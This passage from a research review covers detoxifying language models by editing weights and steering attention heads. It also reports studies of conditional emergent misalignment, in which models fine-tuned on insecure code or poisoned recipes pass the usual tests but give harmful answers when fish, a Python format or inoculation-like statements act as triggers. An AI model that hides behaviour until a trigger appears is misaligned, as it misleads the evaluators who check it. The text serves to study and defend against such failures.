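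Kini and colleagues suspect a general drift away from the behaviour that instruction tuning had produced. To measure it, they calculated how much the probabilities of whole responses differed between a reasoning model and its counterpart. For models of 1.5 billion parameters on toxic prompts with neutral instructions, the difference was 474 after training on written examples, 357 after distillation and 346 after reinforcement learning. The model trained on written examples was also the most toxic, but three models are too few to establish a link. The measure also adds up differences over every token, so a model that writes longer responses will tend to score higher. The researchers describe it as a diagnosis rather than a cause.

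### Removing toxicity from the weights

All of these methods train a model on examples and leave it to the training procedure to decide what changes inside. Another approach is to find the part of the model that represents toxicity and remove it. In *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), Duan, Yin and colleagues do this by editing the feed-forward networks, which are components that add to a model's internal values in every layer. The method has four steps:

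1. They run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and find, in each layer, the directions in which the network's output differs most between the two.
2. They work out which tokens each direction makes more likely, and count how many of the top ones are on a list of offensive words.
3. They keep the directions with unusually high counts, whichever layer they came from, and combine them into a small set of perpendicular directions.
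4. They change the networks' weights so that the output no longer has any component in those directions.

For a single direction v of length 1, the last step replaces the output x with

x − (x · v) v.

If the output has only two numbers, x = (5, 5), and the toxic direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), then x · v is 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The edit also removes the part of any other information that lies along v, so it can damage harmless writing.

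The researchers remove a set of directions because removing individual components barely reduced toxicity. When they switched off the 500 components most closely linked to toxicity in a small Qwen3 model, the toxicity score fell by only 0.04. The remaining components could still combine to produce much the same output.

They tested the edit on base models with about 1,200 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, chosen because they tend to lead to toxic text, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Detoxify. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

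| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, edited | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, edited | Fluency, original | Fluency, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.38 | 5.41 | 5.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.14 | 5.59 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.16 | 5.44 | 5.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 17.37 | 5.40 | 4.94 |

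The edit roughly halved toxicity, but perplexity rose by 5% to 15% and fluency fell slightly. As a control, Duan and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. Toxicity barely changed, although perplexity rose by at least as much in all four models, so the drop in toxicity depends on which directions are removed. The edit also reduced toxicity more than training on preferred responses did, and it used 500 pairs of examples instead of 2,000.

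However, the simpler method of having Qwen3-8B examine its own output did about as well, with a toxicity score of 0.243 and almost no change in perplexity. The edit may also be better at removing swearing than politely worded hatred, because it selects directions by their link to offensive words. It also applies everywhere, including in a novelist's dialogue or a historian's quotation.

Such methods, when pushed too far, reduce toxicity only by making the text incoherent. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. With 72 heads and a moderate strength, Llama-3-8B had a toxicity score of 0.32 and a fluency score of 1.28. Doubling the strength lowered toxicity to 0.01 but cut fluency to 0.45 and more than doubled perplexity. With gentler settings, toxicity as rated by two people on 60 texts fell modestly, from 0.240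 to 0.184.

### Behaviour that returns in certain contexts

A lower score after further training could mean that the model has lost a behaviour, or that it now shows the behaviour only in contexts the test did not include. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases of the second kind. It builds on the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which models trained only to write insecure code also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

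One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no harmful answers to the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

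The researchers got stronger effects by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to at most 0.4% of the usual questions. The researchers then added an instruction to write the answer inside Python code, as in the bad examples. This raised the rate to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the training examples were insecure code. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%.

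Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterwards, the models could pass the usual tests but still give harmful answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code examples.

The third remedy was inoculation prompting, which adds to the bad training examples a statement that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as that the user wants it. This also worked on the usual questions, but statements of a similar form could bring the behaviour back, even ones with the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker but still present when the model had written the training examples itself or when the examples included reasoning.

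These results resemble the mode switch in the artificial grammars, except that the trigger is fish or a code format instead of an early error. More good examples train the model to behave well in contexts like theirs, but don't train it to act differently elsewhere. The remedies still reduced harmful answers overall, including in the contexts where those answers reappeared.

The triggers in these experiments were harmless features such as fish or a code format, so the study does not show that an abusive prefix would undo a model's safety training. The earlier toxicity tests do fit that idea, because the instruction-tuned models rarely wrote abuse after harmless prompts but often did after toxic ones. Their training had evidently not removed the ability. A developer checking whether training has removed a behaviour should therefore also test prompts that look like the bad training data, such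 as half a forum post with no accompanying request.

### The price of ignoring context

A model that ignored its context would avoid every problem in this section, but it could not complete anything. Training that always presents some part of the context as wrong carries a milder form of this risk, because it can teach the model to ignore or reject that part even when it is right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, and users' suggestions are right 80% of the time. The model scores 80% if it always accepts the suggestion, 60% if it ignores suggestions, and at most 20% if it has learned to always reject them.

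The training on planted mistakes could teach a model to rule out whatever answer is planted, because the planted answers were wrong and avoiding them made a right answer more likely. One of Nam and colleagues' results is consistent with this. After the training, Gemma-2-2B got 14.1% of the GPQA questions right at its first attempt with nothing planted, but 33.8% after three planted wrong answers. A model that ruled out the planted option and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%.

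Another possible explanation is that the planted answers showed Gemma the right format. A score of 14.1% on questions with four options is below chance, which suggests that the grading program could not parse many of the answers. Testing the trained models with correct suggestions would show whether they have learned to judge suggestions on their merits or to distrust them. Models that judge suggestions on their merits would accept most of the correct ones, while models that distrust suggestions would score lower than they do without any.

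Training on a mixture of good and bad context should reduce the risk, since training on both valid and false rules made the largest Qwen3 model in the earlier tests better at handling both. For code completion, a similar mixture would include correct drafts that look odd, such as one where the balance is deliberately the amount a customer owes, so that the model isn't rewarded for changing correct code.
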